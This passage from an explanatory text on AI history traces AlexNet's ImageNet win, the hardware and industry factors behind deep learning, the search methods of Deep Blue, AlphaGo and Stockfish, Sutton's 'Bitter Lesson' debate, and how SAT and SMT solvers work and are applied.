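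A single network of this design had an error rate of 18.2% in the 2012 contest. Averaging the predictions of five such networks lowered it to 16.4%. The figure people usually quote, 15.3%, comes from adding to that average two networks that had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%.

| Year | Winner | Where it came from | Error (five guesses) |
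|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Designed features | NEC, with two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Designed features | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Start-up company | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Microsoft | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Momenta (a company) and Oxford | 2.25% |

All the winners from 2012 on were convolutional networks. In 2013, 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three contests combined, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority used such networks. A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the task, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), so ResNet had done better than that by 2015. The classification contest ended in 2017 because it had little left to measure.

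AlexNet's first layer learned filters for edges at various angles and for blobs of colour. SIFT also measures edge directions, so the experts had been right to start with edges. But they had not managed to design the sequence of features that builds on edges, which is why depth mattered. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle convolutional layers, the error rate on a single guess rose by about two percentage points, even though each of those layers held no more than 1% of the weights.

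### What the labelled pictures made possible

Before ImageNet, most labelled collections held tens of thousands of pictures. That was enough for handwritten digits, where error rates had already fallen below 0.3%, but objects in ordinary photographs vary far more. A network with 60 million weights can memorise a small collection and then do badly on new pictures.

The 1.2 million training pictures were barely enough to set the network's 60 million weights. Each label picks one of 1,000 categories, which is about 10 bits of information, so the labels together supply roughly 12 million bits. Krizhevsky and colleagues enlarged the training set by cutting slightly smaller squares out of each picture and mirroring them, which gave 2,048 variants of each. They also used dropout, which switches off half the units in certain layers at random during training, so that no unit can depend on particular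 others. When either measure was left out, the network substantially overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training pictures.

But the teams with designed features had the same 1.2 million pictures, and some had been working with them since 2010. Their features were fixed in advance, so extra examples could improve only the later steps, while AlexNet could use them to improve every layer. The amount of data therefore helps explain why a convolutional network could win in 2012 and not in 1990, but not why the designed features lost to it. *Academic competitions* (2023) similarly treats the contest as a catalyst and test bed for deep learning, not as the cause of the new methods.

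The supply of pictures also owed little to AI research. IEEE Spectrum attributes it to the web, digital cameras and smartphones. IBM's translation group had likewise depended on text that Canada's parliament produced for its own purposes.

### Why graphics processors suit networks and not logic

Each output of a filter is a sum of products that does not depend on any other output in the same layer. For one picture, AlexNet's first layer needs roughly a hundred million multiplications, and a machine with enough arithmetic units could do them all at once. The other layers also reduce to multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Games need the same kind of arithmetic to calculate the colours of millions of pixels, so chipmakers such as Nvidia had filled graphics processors with small arithmetic units, 512 of them in the GTX 580. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a system for running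 other programs on these chips, and Krizhevsky wrote AlexNet in it.

These units are fast partly because they work in groups that carry out the same instruction at once on different numbers. Logical search can rarely be done this way. Suppose 32 units each explore a different branch of a search. One has to apply a rule, another has to go back from a dead end, and a third has to look up a fact in memory. The group can carry out only one of these instructions at a time, so the other units wait, and in the worst case 32 units are no faster than one. Many steps also depend on the result of the step before, as they did when XCON's rules changed its working memory. An ordinary processor is much better at this kind of work because it uses much of its chip to predict the next instruction and keep recent data nearby.

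In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. The training procedure and the convolutional design were both in place by 1989, but most researchers did not take deep networks seriously until the 2010s. Ordinary processors fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, which makes the large matrix multiplications in neural networks very slow. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

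Hooker thinks logic-based AI had earlier benefited from software and hardware that happened to suit it. Lisp and Prolog, the main AI languages until the mid-1990s, were well suited to logical expressions, while most people building neural networks had to write them in low-level languages. Several specialised computers of the 1980s, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, also suited logic. She worries that today's chips may disadvantage other ideas in the same way. Capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix arithmetic. A new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so few people will build one for an unproven idea.

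Hardware explains the long delay before neural networks succeeded much better than it explains the decline of logic. Ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, and logic-based programs could use that speed without special machines, as the buyers of Lisp machines had discovered. Yet logic lost its lead in those same decades. Methods based on designed features could also use the new hardware. The University of Amsterdam team that won the 2011 contest for locating objects trained its classifier on a graphics processor. Hooker concedes that nobody can easily test whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But the network's advantage over designed features was that it kept improving with more computing, a pattern that Richard Sutton later described across AI in his essay "The Bitter Lesson".

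### Companies move in

Companies reacted quickly. In 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a start-up founded by Geoffrey Hinton and his students Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever (see the Papernotes notes on AlexNet). Later that year Facebook hired LeCun to run a new AI laboratory. Google bought the London company DeepMind in early 2014.

MIT Sloan summarised a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson that measured how far this shift went:

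| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| North American AI doctoral graduates who went to companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time for which companies, alone or with universities, held the best result on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

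Companies' share of papers less than doubled in twenty years, while their share of the largest models rose almost ninefold. Universities still publish much of the research but have largely stopped building the biggest systems. In 2021 the average company model for image recognition was 29 times the size of the average academic one. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

Other studies suggest that this affects which topics researchers choose. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) analysed papers in an open online archive and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Research involving companies was less varied than university research. Company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing, and did less work on other methods, ethical questions and uses such as health care. They were also more influential, and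 *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites the same research group's finding that papers with a company author receive about twice as many citations as others. The difference in citations does not prove that companies steered anyone, since they may hire the people whose work gets cited.

### "Bullied by success"

In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, blames the research community more than the companies. He says that researchers are "bullied by success" when whatever currently works crowds out what may matter more in the long run. Students want jobs, professors want grants and reviewers like familiar methods, so individually sensible choices can together harm the field without anyone intending it. One young vision researcher told him that a paper without a deep learning component could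 no longer get into a top conference.

But in Darwiche's account, logic had been pushed aside a generation before AlexNet. In the late 1980s, probabilistic methods began to solve problems of common-sense reasoning that had defeated logic for more than ten years. Symbolic logic then almost disappeared from AI courses, and even departments that had been world centres for it barely taught it. Darwiche thinks this later hurt the field, because researchers who wanted to attach probabilities to statements such as "everyone who smokes has a friend who smokes" needed skills in logic that few of them still had. He also remembers bullying from the symbolic side. In the 1980s Stanford had a separate master's degree for building expert systems, and one justification was that ordinary computer science could harm the way of thinking they required.

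Logic has also shrunk in places where AI companies have little influence. In *Logical Foundations*, a personal view of the subject, the logician Gurevich (2021) dates the decline to the 1980s and describes shrinking logic groups in leading mathematics and philosophy departments. The mathematics department of ETH Zurich, once home to famous logicians, replaced none of its last three when they retired. These accounts are anecdotal, but they make it less likely that the technology industry caused logic's decline in universities.

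Darwiche also argues that commercial uses lowered the standard AI had to meet. Early researchers judged translation programs against perfection, but someone reading a foreign web page is happy with the gist, and someone searching for cat pictures tolerates a few wrong results. Companies therefore had many uses for methods that were usually right, and the looser standard made the technical problem much easier. The ImageNet contest was similarly lenient in allowing five guesses per picture. Looser standards may well have favoured statistical methods over logic in the 2000s and 2010s. They explain less about the present, because neural networks went on to meet stricter ones, such as the human error rate on ImageNet.

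### Did the money follow the results?

Company money mostly came after the shift away from logic, so it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Logic was disappearing from AI courses by about 1990. Company laboratories won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011 with hand-designed features, and in 2012 three people at a university beat them using two video-game graphics cards. After that, companies bought the team's start-up, opened new laboratories and came to dominate large models almost completely. Companies also had no standing preference against logic. They had paid for expert systems while those seemed to work, and moved on when the results disappointed them.

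Some industry money did come before the 2012 contest, however. Bell Laboratories paid for LeCun's work on convolutional networks, IBM paid for statistical speech recognition, Nvidia developed CUDA before most AI researchers cared about it, and Google trained a neural network on 16,000 cores. These investments helped to make AlexNet possible. But the video game market, rather than a plan for AI, had paid for the development of AlexNet's graphics processors, and Google's much more expensive project was not the one that convinced the field.

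After 2012, money and results reinforced each other. Better networks attracted investment, which paid for larger networks and the people who could build them. That left fewer researchers to try anything else, and a neglected method can fall further behind simply because few people work on it. This could explain part of today's gap between neural networks and other methods, but not how the gap first opened.

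Researchers do not generally think that neural networks have made symbolic methods unnecessary. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), surveyed 475 people, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. About three quarters doubted that scaling up current methods would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 60% expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like reasoning to be symbolic. Some of the academics may have built careers on such methods, and the field has changed quickly since they made these forecasts in early 2025. The survey does suggest that many researchers who work on neural networks do not believe that networks alone are sufficient.

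## Chess and Go: search kept, expert knowledge removed

The strongest chess and Go programs already combine a neural network with a symbolic method, which is roughly what many of the surveyed researchers expect human-like reasoning to need. The network judges positions, and a search procedure tries out moves and replies by the exact rules of the game. In the decades after 1997, programmers removed the chess and Go expertise that people had written into the programs, but they kept search, the oldest tool of symbolic AI.

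### Looking ahead with alpha–beta pruning

A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game. It looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a formula called an evaluation function, and works backward from the scores, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose it has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each:

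| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, then two replies not examined | 2 at most |
| C | 6, 4, 7 | 4 |

After A, the opponent will pick the reply that leaves 3, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B leaves 2, so B is worth at most 2. Since A already guarantees 3, the program can skip the other two replies to B. C is worth 4, so the program plays C after scoring seven positions instead of nine.

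This way of skipping branches is called alpha–beta pruning, and it always finds a move as good as the full search would. How much work it saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If the program had started with C, it would have needed only one reply to reject A and one to reject B, and would have scored five positions in total. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a full search eight turns ahead (four by each side) scores more than 2 trillion positions. With perfect ordering, alpha–beta scores only about 3 million.

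### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It ran on a 30-node supercomputer with 16 special chess chips in each node, and it examined about 200 million positions a second. Each chip had its own circuits for generating moves, controlling the search and scoring positions. Deep Blue used alpha–beta search. Some accounts say it used Monte Carlo tree search, but that method dates from 2006.

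Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, credited its success to speed, search extensions that followed some lines deeper than others, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The designers wanted the chips to contain every evaluation term in the chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computer players.

Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 8,000 features. The physicist Michael Nielsen describes one about rooks, which are stronger on a column with no pawns in the way. If the pawn in the way could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the column, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the bonus for an open column. That refinement was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Many other features came from experts' analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost.

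This was knowledge engineering, comparable in size to XCON's rules, but search made errors less serious. A badly judged chess feature shifts a score a little, and looking further ahead often exposes the mistake, whereas one missing XCON rule could leave disk drives unplaced. Most earlier game programmers had also run into the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. They had settled for simple evaluation functions because a little knowledge with deep search beat more elaborate attempts to imitate human thinking.

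### Why the same recipe failed at Go

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimate that a player typically has 250 legal moves per turn in Go and 35 in chess, and that a game typically lasts 150 turns in Go and 80 in chess. At those rates, looking four turns ahead leads to about 3.9 billion positions in Go and 1.5 million in chess.

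The lack of a good evaluation function was probably the worse problem. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go all stones are alike, and a group's worth depends on whether the opponent can eventually surround it, which may take dozens of moves to settle. Nobody managed to write a fast formula for that, so alpha–beta had no reliable scores to work backward from.

Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, judges a position without the formula. The program plays the position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counts the wins. It runs more playouts for moves that have done well so far. This brought Go programs to strong amateur level, although they still relied on hand-designed patterns to choose sensible moves during the playouts.

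### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind's AlphaGo added two convolutional networks, which processed the 19 × 19 board much as AlexNet processed a photograph. The policy network gives each legal move a probability. It learned from 30 million positions in games people had played online, and it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. The value network estimates who will win. When trained on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same winner. DeepMind therefore had AlphaGo play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each.

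The search builds up a tree by simulating one line of play after another. At each position in a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, here on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). P is the policy network's probability for it, N is how often the search has tried it, T is the number of simulations for all the moves together, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. With c = 1 and invented figures after 100 simulations, the three candidates look like this:

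| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 | 70 | 0.6 × 10 / 71 = 0.085 | 0.185 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.3 | 25 | 0.3 × 10 / 26 = 0.115 | 0.175 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 × 10 / 6 = 0.167 | 0.207 |

The search tries C next because C has had only five trials, even though it has the worst average and the network gave it a low probability. If the new simulation goes badly and returns −0.26, C's average falls to −0.01 and its total to 0.134, so the search goes back to A. If the simulation returns 0.64, C's total rises to 0.284 and the search keeps exploring C. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

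AlphaGo scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout. This mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. The search worked better with a policy network trained only to imitate human players than with a stronger one improved through self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a varied set of good moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single best one.

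In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

### AlphaGo Zero, with and without search

In 2017 DeepMind trained a Go program without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes this program, AlphaGo Zero, which used one network to both choose moves and evaluate positions, ran no playouts, and took only the stones on the board as input. It started from random play and improved by playing itself, with 1,600 search simulations for each move.

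The training works because a search usually finds better moves than the network that guides it. In the example above, the network gave A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search spent 70%, 25% and 5% of its simulations on them. Training moves the network's probabilities toward the search's percentages, and its estimate of the winner toward the game's actual result. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which provides better targets for the next round.

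After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. DeepMind rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (same method, but started from human games and used hand-designed features) | 4,858 |
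| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | 3,055 |

Removing human games and features raised the program's Elo rating by 327 points, while removing search at playing time lowered it by 2,130. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. It was still nearly as strong as the program that had beaten a European champion, but even that strength came from search, which had produced its training targets. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network that played fast online chess at grandmaster level without search, but it too had learned from search, through about 15 billion scores calculated by the chess program Stockfish.

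AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, while the chess program Stockfish examined 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Each game needed its own training, however, and as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

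### Stockfish adopts a small network

The volunteers who maintain Stockfish, a free chess program, kept its alpha–beta search instead of adopting AlphaZero's kind, but replaced its evaluation function with a neural network. The network had to be very small because alpha–beta needs millions of scores a second. A typical chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program updates the affected parts and reuses the rest, which an ordinary processor can do quickly. This technique came from shogi programs.

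Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (2020) reports a 60,000-game match between a version with the neural network and one with the handcrafted evaluation. The network version won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 Elo points. The network had learned from the scores of millions of positions searched to moderate depth. Stockfish contained both evaluations until 2024, when the developers removed the handcrafted one in version 16.1.

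Developers have since put some chess knowledge back into the network's inputs. The network in Stockfish 18 (January 2026) receives information about which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19, released later that year, added information about pairs of pawns. The developers chose these features, but the network learns in training how much weight to give them. The training scores now come from Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish regularly wins the computer chess championships, so the best chess program still uses Deep Blue's search method.

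### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) draws a general conclusion from chess, Go, speech and vision. The available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so the obvious way to get better results is to add human knowledge of the subject. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and over a somewhat longer period the methods that can use far more of it win.

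In the pattern Sutton describes, researchers build knowledge into their programs, and this always helps at first and pleases them. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that scales up computing "by search and learning". Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers had wanted methods based on their own understanding to succeed.

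Sutton names search and learning together as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, though people often cite the essay as an argument for neural networks over symbolic AI. His first example is Deep Blue, which used little learning. His argument therefore counts against the hand-written parts of symbolic AI, such as Cyc's assertions and Deep Blue's rook bonuses, but in favor of search.

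Search does not scale on every problem, though. Cyc's general theorem prover also used search, and it kept timing out despite decades of faster computers. A chess program can score any position it reaches and drop the bad ones, but nobody had a good measure of how promising a half-finished chain of common-sense reasoning was. AlphaGo's networks provided such a measure for Go positions, and later programs did the same for partial mathematical proofs.

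Sutton oversimplifies some of the history. Harpy, which won the speech contest of the 1970s, used a hand-written grammar and an efficient search, though Sutton credits the win to statistical methods. Nielsen disputes Sutton's account of Deep Blue, whose success he attributes to expert knowledge as well as search. Deep Blue did rely on search more than its rivals, as Sutton says, but that does not show that expert knowledge was useless in 1997.

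Nielsen also complains that "ultimately" gives no date. He guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, and a rough calculation supports him. In its three-day training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of perhaps 200 moves, with 1,600 simulations per move, or about 1.6 trillion uses of the network. Each use took something like 17 billion arithmetic operations. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed several centuries to do that. Chess has a smaller board and would have needed less computation, but still far too much for 1997, so the Deep Blue team was right to write down chess knowledge.

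### Where the human ingenuity went

Rodney Brooks, whose ACRONYM program had looked for aircraft in photographs, replied within a week. *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019) argued that people had only moved their ingenuity to a different place. His first example was convolution, which people build into a network. Making the network learn it instead would multiply the cost of training. People also design the training procedure, assemble and label the data, and build special chips. Brooks wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity and human work.

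AlphaGo Zero's results support him on design. DeepMind compared its network with the older kind used in AlphaGo Lee, training both on the same games. Adding shortcut connections between layers, an idea from image recognition, gained over 600 Elo points, and using one network for both moves and values gained about 600 more. Together, these two human design choices gained more than three times as many points as dropping human games and features.

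But neither decision uses any knowledge of Go. The shortcut connections that helped with photographs also helped with Go, while Deep Blue's rule about rooks and pawns is useless outside chess. Sutton has since said that researchers need "fancy algorithms", provided that these scale with computing. If so, much of what Brooks counts as human ingenuity is compatible with Sutton's essay, though its tone makes this easy to miss.

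Brooks's example of convolution has been partly tested. In 2020 a Google team trained a transformer, which had almost no built-in assumptions about images, to classify pictures. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, and better when trained on 300 million. So built-in knowledge can make up for missing data, as Krizhevsky and colleagues had argued for AlexNet, but it can become unnecessary when there is enough data. Whether knowledge or data is easier to supply depends on the subject. Nielsen cites physicists whose networks hardly worked on some problems until the physicists built in the symmetries of the physical laws.

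Brooks also expected the slowing of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to make Sutton's approach impractical. That has not happened so far, because companies have kept increasing the computing power behind their largest models by buying many more chips, as well as better ones. His warning that only very rich companies could afford the approach has held up.

### Perfect rules and unlimited games

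Games suit Sutton's argument unusually well. AlphaGo Zero's developers listed the Go knowledge it still had: the complete rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. The rules matter most because they let the program work out the exact result of any sequence of moves and determine who won. They also make data easy to generate, since the program can always play another game. A medical program like MYCIN could not generate data this way, because it could not treat the same patient a thousand times to see which drug works best.

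Sutton makes a similar point in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview. He says programs can plan in games and mathematics because people already know exactly what each step does. He thinks the field still lacks programs that learn how the world works and then plan with what they have learned, though he allows that there may be a rare exception.

DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned its own model for looking ahead, without being given the rules, and matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. It also did well on 57 Atari video games, but it needed about 20 billion frames of each, which only a simulator can supply. Perfect rules therefore seem easier to do without than plentiful practice.

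### Sutton on language models

Many people in the industry see large language models as the best confirmation of the essay, since they improved enormously as companies trained them with more computing power. Sutton is less sure. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. In the 2026 interview he called language models both a positive and a negative example, because text let them scale far but the internet is finite. He also called artificially generated training data "a big mistake", since any simulated world is much simpler than the real one.

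Patel proposed a compromise in which a system starts from a language model and then learns from experience. Sutton replied that this was possible in principle, but that in every earlier case researchers had become attached to the human knowledge and lost to people who scaled more general methods. Go is the closest precedent, since AlphaGo began with human games and AlphaGo Zero, which used none, overtook it within two years.

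The analogy is weaker where there is no simulator and no agreed winner. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because any finished game, however bad, has a result to learn from. Random strings of words almost never solve a problem, so a program that started from nothing would get hardly any useful feedback. Developers have followed something like Patel's plan, training models first on human text and then by trial and error on mathematics and programming tasks with checkable answers, and this has worked very well. When Patel raised the models' success at mathematical competitions, Sutton said that mathematics was "more like standard planning", where a program can have a clear goal and work out the consequences of its steps. Sutton's prediction is therefore mainly about the physical world and everyday life, where no program can check an answer against known rules.

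## Solvers and program search: where logic-based methods kept working

Like games and mathematics, some practical problems have exact rules. A chip designer can state precisely what a circuit has to compute, and a cloud company can state precisely who may open a file. Logic-based programs improved enormously on such problems during the same decades that logic lost its lead in AI. Since 2019, researchers have also been able to use a set of puzzles on small coloured grids to compare searching for explicit rules with neural networks.

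### The satisfiability problem

A satisfiability (SAT) problem has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses. A clause is a set of alternatives joined by "or", such as "Ann works or Fay works", and it holds if at least one alternative is true. A SAT solver is a program that finds values that make every clause hold or proves that none exist.

A program can check a proposed answer easily by reading through the clauses, but finding one can be very hard. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a computer can translate into SAT any problem whose solutions it can check quickly. A method that solved every SAT problem quickly would therefore also solve thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and design. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, and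 every known method becomes impractically slow on some inputs.

### How a solver learns from a conflict

Suppose a café manager has to decide which of six people work on Saturday, under five rules:

| | Rule | As a clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If Ann works, Ben works | not Ann, or Ben |
| 2 | If Ann and Dan both work, Cat works | not Ann, or not Dan, or Cat |
| 3 | Ben and Cat can't both work | not Ben, or not Cat |
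| 4 | Ann or Fay works | Ann, or Fay |
| 5 | Eve and Fay can't both work | not Eve, or not Fay |

The solver starts by guessing that Dan works. This forces nothing, so it also guesses that Eve works. Now Fay can't work (rule 5), so Ann has to (rule 4). Because Ann works, Ben has to (rule 1), and because Ann and Dan both work, Cat has to as well (rule 2). But Ben and Cat can't both work (rule 3), so the solver has reached a conflict.

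At this point, solvers of the 1960s undid the latest guess and tried the opposite, without recording anything. A modern solver works backward from the broken rule, which is that Ben and Cat can't both work. Cat is working only because Ann and Dan are, so Ben, Ann and Dan can't all work. Ben is working only because Ann is, so Ann and Dan can't both work. The solver adds this to its list as a sixth clause, "not Ann, or not Dan".

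The solver then returns to the point where its only guess was that Dan works. The new clause keeps Ann at home, so Fay works (rule 4) and Eve doesn't (rule 5). Only rule 3 is left to satisfy, and the solver does so by leaving Ben at home. Dan and Fay can run the café, with or without Cat.

Guessing Eve led to the conflict only by bringing in Ann, so the new clause does not mention Eve. That is why the clause is so useful in a large problem. Without it, a solver can run into the same clash under every combination of unrelated guesses, and 20 unrelated yes-or-no guesses allow about a million combinations. The learned clause rules out the clash in all of them.

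João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah at the University of Michigan introduced this method, conflict-driven clause learning, in their solver GRASP in 1996.

### Why clause learning is not statistical learning

The clause about Ann and Dan follows from rules 1, 2 and 3, so it holds in every valid rota, and, as with any learned clause, no further evidence can reverse it. Solvers discard most of their learned clauses, but only because a long list slows them down. By contrast, when the shop's refund program changed a weight after a mistake, the new weight was a guess about future messages, and the next labelled message could reverse it. Because the clause follows from the rules, it contains nothing that was not already implicit in them, and if the manager changes the rules, the solver may have to start again from nothing.

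The solver chooses its next guess by a method closer to statistics. Chaff, a solver from Princeton University (2001), gave each variable a score, raised it when the variable took part in a conflict and reduced old scores over time. In 2016 researchers at the University of Waterloo treated the choice of guess as a reinforcement learning problem, and a solver built on their work won the main track of that year's SAT competition. A solver can use unreliable predictions safely because a bad guess slows it down but cannot make the answer wrong.

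### From a hundred variables to millions

In the early 1990s solvers could handle practical problems with about a hundred variables, and twenty years later they routinely handled a million or more. Besides clause learning, much of the gain came from better bookkeeping. A solver spends most of its time working out forced consequences, and a clause can force a variable's value only when all but one of its alternatives are false. The solver Chaff therefore watched two alternatives in each clause and did not check the clause again until one of them became false.

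Faster computers also helped. In 2020, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran twenty-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. This partly fits Sutton's "bitter lesson". Clause learning is a general method with no built-in knowledge of particular subjects, as Sutton would recommend. But faster hardware alone does not explain its success, since an old solver on a new machine still failed on problems that a new solver could finish on an old one.

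### Why worst-case theory did not predict this

Cook's theorem concerns the hardest problems of each size, and the problems engineers write down are seldom among them. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman looked for small sets of variables that, once set correctly, let a solver deduce all the others. In a delivery-planning problem with about 6,800 variables, they found a set of 12, which has only 4,096 possible combinations of values. Clause learning seems to find such variables on its own, because they keep appearing in conflicts.

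Without that kind of structure, problems can be as hard as the theory predicts. Randomly generated formulas with only a few hundred variables can be too hard for the best solvers when each clause has three alternatives and there are a little over four clauses per variable. Easy puzzles can be too hard as well. A child can see that 21 pigeons won't fit into 20 holes without sharing, but a solver that only derives clauses from other clauses can't count the pigeons. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of any such proof that the pigeons won't fit grows exponentially with the number of holes.

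Nobody can fully explain what makes a problem easy for a solver. Researchers can point to structure in a problem after a solver succeeds, but they cannot reliably predict whether an unfamiliar problem will take a second or a century.

### Chips, software and cloud permissions

In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor divided some numbers incorrectly. Intel estimated that the error affected about one in nine billion random divisions, and it set aside $475 million to replace the chips. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find an error that rare, and no machine can try all 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit inputs.

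A SAT solver can check whether two circuits agree on every possible input without trying the inputs one by one. Suppose an engineer replaces a circuit with a faster one. A program writes clauses that describe both circuits, gives them the same inputs, and adds a clause stating that their outputs differ. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the clauses, those values include an input that exposes a bug. If it proves that no such values exist, the circuits agree on every input. Multiplication remains hard to check with clause learning alone, so chipmakers combine clause learning with algebraic methods.

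Software uses variables that hold numbers and text as well as true or false. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, handle these by treating a statement such as "x > 5" as a true-or-false variable. If the SAT part makes both "x > 5" and "x < 3" true, an arithmetic module detects the contradiction and returns a new clause forbidding the pair. Like Cyc, an SMT solver has a separate engine for each kind of reasoning, but it has only a handful, while Cyc needed more than a thousand.

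Microsoft used an SMT solver to look for security holes in Windows 7. Its tool SAGE ran a program on an ordinary file, recorded the condition at every branch in the code, reversed one condition, and had the solver construct a file that would make the program take the other branch. SAGE found about a third of the bugs that Microsoft discovered by feeding programs damaged files. It usually ran last, so the other tools had already missed the bugs it found.

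Amazon's cloud service lets customers write policies about who may do what with their data, and these policies can interact as unexpectedly as XCON's rules did. Since 2018 Amazon has translated the policies into logic. To check that no outsider can read a folder, it uses a solver to search for a read request from an outsider that the policy would allow. By 2022 the company was running about a billion of these queries a day.

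Mathematicians have used solvers too. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number could be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825. By splitting the problem into parts and using its symmetries, they reduced it to about a trillion cases, which 800 processor cores worked through in two days. A separate program checked the 200-terabyte proof, but the proof contains no explanation of why the limit is 7,825.

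All these uses depend on people stating exactly what they want. A solver contains almost no knowledge about the world, so its success supports the inference engines of logic-based AI, but not the hand-written knowledge bases that Cyc and the expert systems depended on. Solvers are also fast in large part because their languages are far less expressive than Cyc's.

### Constraint programming

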